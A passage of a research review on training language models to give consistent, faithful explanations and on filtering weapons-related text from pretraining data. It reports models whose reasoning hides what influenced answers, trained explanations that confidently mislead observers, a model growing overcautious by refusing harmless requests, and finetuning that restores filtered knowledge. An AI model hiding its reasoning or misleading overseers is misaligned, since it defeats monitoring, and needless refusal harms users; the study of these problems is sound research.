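Finetuning sometimes raised consistency by changing the explanation. Before training, the model explained an answer about the series *The Flash* by claiming that TV shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. This explanation correctly predicted none of its answers to related questions. In other cases, the explanation stayed almost the same and the model's answers to related questions changed. For a question about the order of two Marvel films, the model gave the same two release dates before and after training, but consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its related answers now agreed with those dates.

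Consistency improved by a relative 5.7% on questions the model answered correctly, but by only 1.2% on those it got wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers come from questions beyond the model's ability, where it makes things up inconsistently. The smaller gain on wrong answers limits the method's use as a safeguard, since people most need a reliable explanation when the answer is wrong. The training did make inconsistency a slightly better sign of a wrong answer, as the correlation between consistency and correctness rose from 0.099 to 0.185. That is still weaker than the link between sensitivity and error in Chen's earlier work on prompting.

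### Consistent but wrong

The bird example also shows that a model can be consistent and still wrong. The model could become consistent by withdrawing the claim that all birds can fly, or by starting to answer that penguins can fly. The paper's own sample of training data does the second: "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".

Claude 2's instructions make this outcome likely whenever the starting explanation is false. Its prompt includes the earlier worked example about omnivores and chopsticks, where the expected answer is that pigs can use chopsticks. Average accuracy still rose, presumably because most of the explanations in the data were sound. Consistent mistakes also have an advantage, because a reader who sees "all birds can fly" knows that the claim is false and can guess where the model will go wrong. The reader couldn't do this if the model's explanations had no bearing on its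 other answers.

Consistency also doesn't show that the explanation caused the answer. In the earlier example, a model rejects women but gives their lack of experience as the reason. If the women in the test have less experience than the men, every answer will match the explanation. Only a question that separates gender from experience, such as one about an experienced woman, would reveal the real cause. GPT-4 is asked for cases that the explanation settles, and those don't have to include such a question.

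Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, trained models for consistent explanations and also measured faithfulness. Consistency, which they measured differently from Chen, improved by 43% to 292% across three model families, while faithfulness improved by at most 9.7%. The percentages are not directly comparable, but a very large gain in consistency evidently need not bring a large gain in faithfulness.

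### Training on what the model actually does

EC-finetuning takes its training answers from Claude 2 and never checks how the model being trained answers the related questions. The method therefore teaches a general habit of consistency and relies on that habit carrying over. Later methods compare the model's explanation with its own behaviour.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, name EC-finetuning as one of the two methods most similar to theirs. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model reads the first model's chain of thought and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right. Training then makes the first model more likely to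 produce the successful version and less likely to produce the misleading one. The model can still follow the professor's answer, provided its reasoning shows that it is doing so.

On planted cues, the method raised the monitoring score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by about 35 points. The score combines how often the second model detects a cue that changed the answer with how often it correctly dismisses one that didn't. On ordinary related questions, which are much closer to those in Chen's work, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement did not carry over to cues against an answer rather than for it. Planted cues are probably easier because the explanation has only one known influence to mention, while a general explanation has to cover whatever the next question tests.

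Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, let the researcher choose which side to change. A model writes a rule describing how it handles some type of request, and separately responds to a request of that type. A panel of language-model judges scores how well the response fits the rule. The training loss, which falls as the fit improves, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}},$$

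where the first term changes only the responses and the second only the rules. With $\lambda = 0$, the model learns to describe what it already does. With $\lambda = 1$, it learns to do what it has described.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. After training on explanations alone, the model refused 92% of the new requests that its rules implied it would refuse, up from 36%. The normalised simulatability gain, the measure Mayne and colleagues introduced, rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Training on behaviour alone cut successful attacks on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. But the model's rules then made an observer's predictions worse (a gain of −0.29), and the model refused 10% of harmless requests instead of 1%.

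These gains are much larger than Chen's, but the problem is narrower. The observer only has to predict whether the model will refuse, in a domain where the model trained on hundreds of similar requests. Pres and colleagues also had to block some trivial solutions. Without safeguards, models often came to explain everything with the principle "be safe", which fits almost any response and predicts very little. Precision alone can't rule out such vague explanations, and the EC-finetuning study didn't also report generality. The team did check that neither longer nor shorter explanations scored better, but this doesn't rule out vagueness, because an explanation of any length can be vague.

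### Explaining unexpected behaviour

A harder test is to explain something odd that a model did in an ordinary conversation, where nobody planted the cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, describes a system that finds such cases automatically.

The system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects up to 30 responses to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, and a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the conclusion. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b",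 the error appeared in only 1 of 30, suggesting that the original names had caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train two models to explain themselves. Qwen3-8B was trained on 21,780 reports, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 33,922 reports from its own investigations of itself. Each report listed the causes of a behaviour, the experiments that supported them and the hypotheses that had failed. After training, the researchers asked the models to explain new cases. Five other models, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, acted as observers. They read the conversation, with or without the explanation, and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The test covered 1,497 such predictions about the smaller model and 1,076 about the larger one, with answers known from experiments.

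The explanations didn't help any of the observers before training, but afterward they helped the weaker observers and misled the stronger ones. The trained models gave specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. A strong observer could already predict well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make its predictions worse.

A second test used planted hints, which had not appeared in training. The researchers asked each model why it had given its answer, and counted the explanation as correct if it mentioned a hint that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. Accuracy for the 397B model rose from 0.59 to 0.68, where guessing would give 0.50. Most of this gain came from questions where a user had stated an opinion about a moral dispute. On exam questions with planted cues, accuracy rose by only about 3 points, which could be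 due to chance.

The 8B model didn't improve at all. It learned to attribute its answers to the user's opinion without learning when that explanation was true. Before training, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterwards, it attributed its answer to that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

Training worked better when the task was a yes-or-no prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and both improved on every test, reaching roughly the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. The improvement doesn't seem to require self-knowledge, because when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed.

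These results look worse for explanations than those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations helped observers predict every model they tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the tasks, since Mayne's study mostly used decisions about structured records and theirs used strange behaviour in long, messy conversations. That seems plausible, because even the untrained explanations, which are the fairer comparison, did not help here.

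The study does not directly test EC-finetuning, because it trained models to imitate written reports, some of them probably partly wrong, and did not reward explanations for being predictive. The researchers also point out that a largely correct explanation may not address the specific edit an observer has to judge. On cases with one clear trigger, the trained models named it more often, though the same system had produced both the training data and the test. Still, the results are a reason for caution about training models to explain themselves, because a model can learn to write more detailed explanations that leave a careful reader worse informed.

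### The 2025 paper on reasoning models

At Anthropic, Chen returned to chains of thought as first author of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before answering, and Chen and colleagues found that this written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer. They concluded that reading it is a promising way to notice bad behaviour during training and testing, but is not enough to rule it out. This account is based only on the paper's abstract because the research tools could not access the full text.

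## Removing weapons-related text before training

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of watching the model for signs that it is helping someone do harm. On 19 August 2025, Anthropic published experiments, with Chen as first author, in which researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the pretraining data and trained new models on the rest.

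Pretraining text comes largely from the internet, and some of it could help a person with basic technical training develop such weapons. Developers usually respond after pretraining, by training the model to refuse or trying to make it "unlearn" the material. Chen and colleagues argue that unlearning is unreliable, because other researchers have recovered supposedly erased knowledge and the process can damage useful skills. Filtering avoids these problems in principle, since the model never learns the material. Chen's work on parallel structures had already shown that changing pretraining text can remove an ability.

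### Choosing a filter

The researchers first use a program called a classifier to score every document for harmfulness. They drop all documents that score above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold removes more. They then add documents from a larger pool until the filtered dataset has as many as the unfiltered one. Otherwise, the filtered model might do worse simply because it was trained on less text. Finally, they train two models from scratch, one on each dataset, and compare them.

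The team tried several kinds of classifier. Some were language models, either finetuned on labelled examples or prompted with a written description of harmful content. Another method compared how well two models predicted a document. If a model specialised in CBRN text did much better than an ordinary model, the document was probably about CBRN. The methods that needed the least compute used word statistics or counted names from a list of sensitive terms.

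No labelled documents existed for testing the classifiers, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. The model produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. A version of the model trained only to be helpful produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The team scored most of the classifiers by F1, where a perfect score is 1.

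Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt scored highest, at 0.96, followed by a much smaller finetuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model instead. They also tried adding a second classifier, but the list of sensitive names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small model already caught most of those documents.

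Adding the prompted Sonnet classifier as a second step made the filter worse. The resulting models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data, even though Sonnet had done best in the F1 test. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt but easier to learn from labelled examples. Part of the rise may be noise, since these models score close to chance. The F1 test was a poor guide to which filter would work. Its documents were all exam answers written by one family of models, and web pages are much messier.

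### The result and its limits

WMDP questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The team therefore measured how much of the margin above guessing survived the filter:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{filtered}} - 25}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25}.$$

At the threshold they selected, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. The margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which gives a score of 0.67, or a reduction of 33%. If every answer was either recalled or guessed at random, the unfiltered model recalled about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%.

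Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction could be between about 22% and 44%. The 33% figure also comes from one of several thresholds, and picking a threshold after seeing the results tends to overstate the reduction slightly.

Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on tests of useful skills at the selected threshold. The team applied the same formula to MMLU and to its chemistry and biology questions, which they expected an overly strict filter to damage first. For prose and code, they compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Maths results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. If the models were also near chance on the science questions, which seems likely, a modest loss there would be hard to detect.

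The main reason for caution is that the model was weak and had little hazardous knowledge even without filtering. Chen and colleagues also describe its size only as "medium", so it is hard to say how the same filter would affect a much more capable model.

WMDP is also an imperfect test, because it measures whether a model can pick out a relevant fact, and a real weapons project would need far more than that. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above either of Chen's models. Chen's team had also used WMDP questions to write the documents for testing classifiers, so the final evaluation was not fully independent of the choice of filter. They did not test whether later finetuning would bring the knowledge back, which they listed as future work.

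Anthropic has not said publicly whether it uses this filter for the Claude models it releases. O'Brien and colleagues counted Anthropic among several developers that had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content without explaining precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about such things. OpenAI did disclose filtering the data for an open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

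### Filtering for open-weight models

Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs its own model can screen requests and answers, but nobody can enforce this screening on a downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues studied filtering for open-weight models at about the same time as Chen's team. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so the score had much more room to fall than in Chen's experiment.

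Their filter had two stages. A keyword list passed about 92% of pretraining documents, and a small language model could review the rest. The review used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the review and removed everything the keyword list flagged.

The team made two harder versions of the exam to stop models from scoring well through test-taking tricks. One kept only the questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that second version, models trained on the filtered data scored no better than chance. The team found no loss of general ability.

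The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, while earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much finetuning in absolute terms, but they think getting good data might be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, since WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

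These results agree with Chen's main finding that filtering can reduce hazardous knowledge with little loss of other skills. They are stronger because the models were better and the tests harder. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the agreement but found it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. O'Brien later worried that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture", and wrote that filtering prevents learning but is insufficient for open-weight models.

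### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Chen's and O'Brien's teams both removed whole documents. This discards useful text when a page contains only one sensitive sentence, and leaves that sentence in the training data when the filter misses the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove only the relevant tokens. The model still trains on the rest of the document, but is never trained to predict the unwanted tokens. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces those tokens in the model's input.

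Their models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a proxy and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation used for the token-filtered model and about 1/30 of that used for the document-filtered model. Token filtering also removed less knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

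The figure of 7,000 is probably rough, because it seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the range of models tested. In a series like this, computation grows with about the square of model size, so the largest model used roughly 900 times as much as the smallest. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering is still very large, and other tests support it. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance, and token filtering reduced the quality of their written medical answers more than document filtering did.

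Strict token filtering also improved refusals, even though it left models knowing less about the subject of the questions they had to refuse. After the same refusal training, models with the strict token filter refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered ones, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model had trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary requests.

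### Knowledge in removable parts

Filters make mistakes, and a larger model may learn more from the few documents they miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore kept the unwanted text and controlled where the model stored what it learned. They reserved a small part of the network, and text labelled as biology could update only that part. They trained the model on some of the other text with the reserved part switched off. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

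This method handles missing labels better because unlabelled related text still tends to update the reserved part of the network. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the team left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 1 million tokens. In a test on Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, the method achieved a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. It needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

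A model with a removable part could also serve users who need different knowledge. Some people need dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, for work such as vaccine research. In a later post, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. With filtering, a company that wanted to offer different knowledge to different users would have to train a separate model for each group.

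In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching modules on or off gave five versions of the model from a single training run, which used a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. The versions closely matched filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

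When half of the data had no labels, the modular model did better than filtering. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, it performed like an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered models. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, as Rathi and Radford had found. That is encouraging for Chen's approach, though 5 billion parameters is still small. Roland and colleagues also don't know how later stages of training would affect the separation.

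### How long the effect lasts

Two studies from 2026 show that a large effect at the end of pretraining may not last. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Their models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger unfiltered ones were better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved with size 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

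The filter was therefore selective, and its effect grew with scale. But further training on the removed kinds of protein restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so data is unlikely to be the bottleneck O'Brien hoped it would be. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

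In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effect of filtering last longer. Their method filters out medical documents and then, at intervals during pretraining, uses some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of finetuning to match an unfiltered model on medical articles, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

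The 0.10 million tokens is far below the 300 million that O'Brien's models withstood, but the two studies used different models, subjects and measures. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed before the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, and some of that improvement probably came from the model adapting to how such articles are written. O'Brien's team tested whether the model could answer questions. A claim that filtering "resists finetuning" therefore means little without a description of the test used.

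### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Filtering affects what a model learns in training, but a user can still paste a document into the prompt, and a model with a search tool can find one itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training.

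This objection is serious and gets stronger as models rely more on tools. If a company needs other safeguards to stop a model from misusing what it finds, it is reasonable to ask what filtering adds. O'Brien and colleagues answer that safeguards fail in different ways. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text, made it harder for models to use the supplied abstracts, while filtering held up much better than circuit breaking against finetuning. Combining the two worked best overall, but neither method, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both finetuning and supplied text.

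O'Brien's team also point out that a person who can search for the information may not need the model. This argument probably weakens as models get better at explaining and applying what they read. O'Brien has since explained that a similar argument from summer 2025 depended on models giving no obvious help to people who already had search tools or the relevant data.

Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives monitoring systems more to detect. That seems right when the task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, but it is less reassuring if the model leaves out some of its reasoning, as Chen's 2025 paper found models often do.

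A filtered model's ability to use text supplied to it can be an advantage for a company that runs its own models. The company could give verified researchers access to a database of sensitive material through the model, and give everyone else the model without the database.

### Filtering text about misaligned AI

Chen and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, using filters against misalignment, where the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. They suggested removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage or scheming, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. A model trained without this text might be less able to misbehave and less inclined to try.

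The evidence supports filtering as a way to keep specific knowledge out of a model more than as a way to prevent bad tendencies. In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues, and separately Kenneth Li and colleagues, found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. If so, a filter could plausibly keep out details of how a monitoring system works, but a model could still pick up a willingness to deceive from almost any novel.
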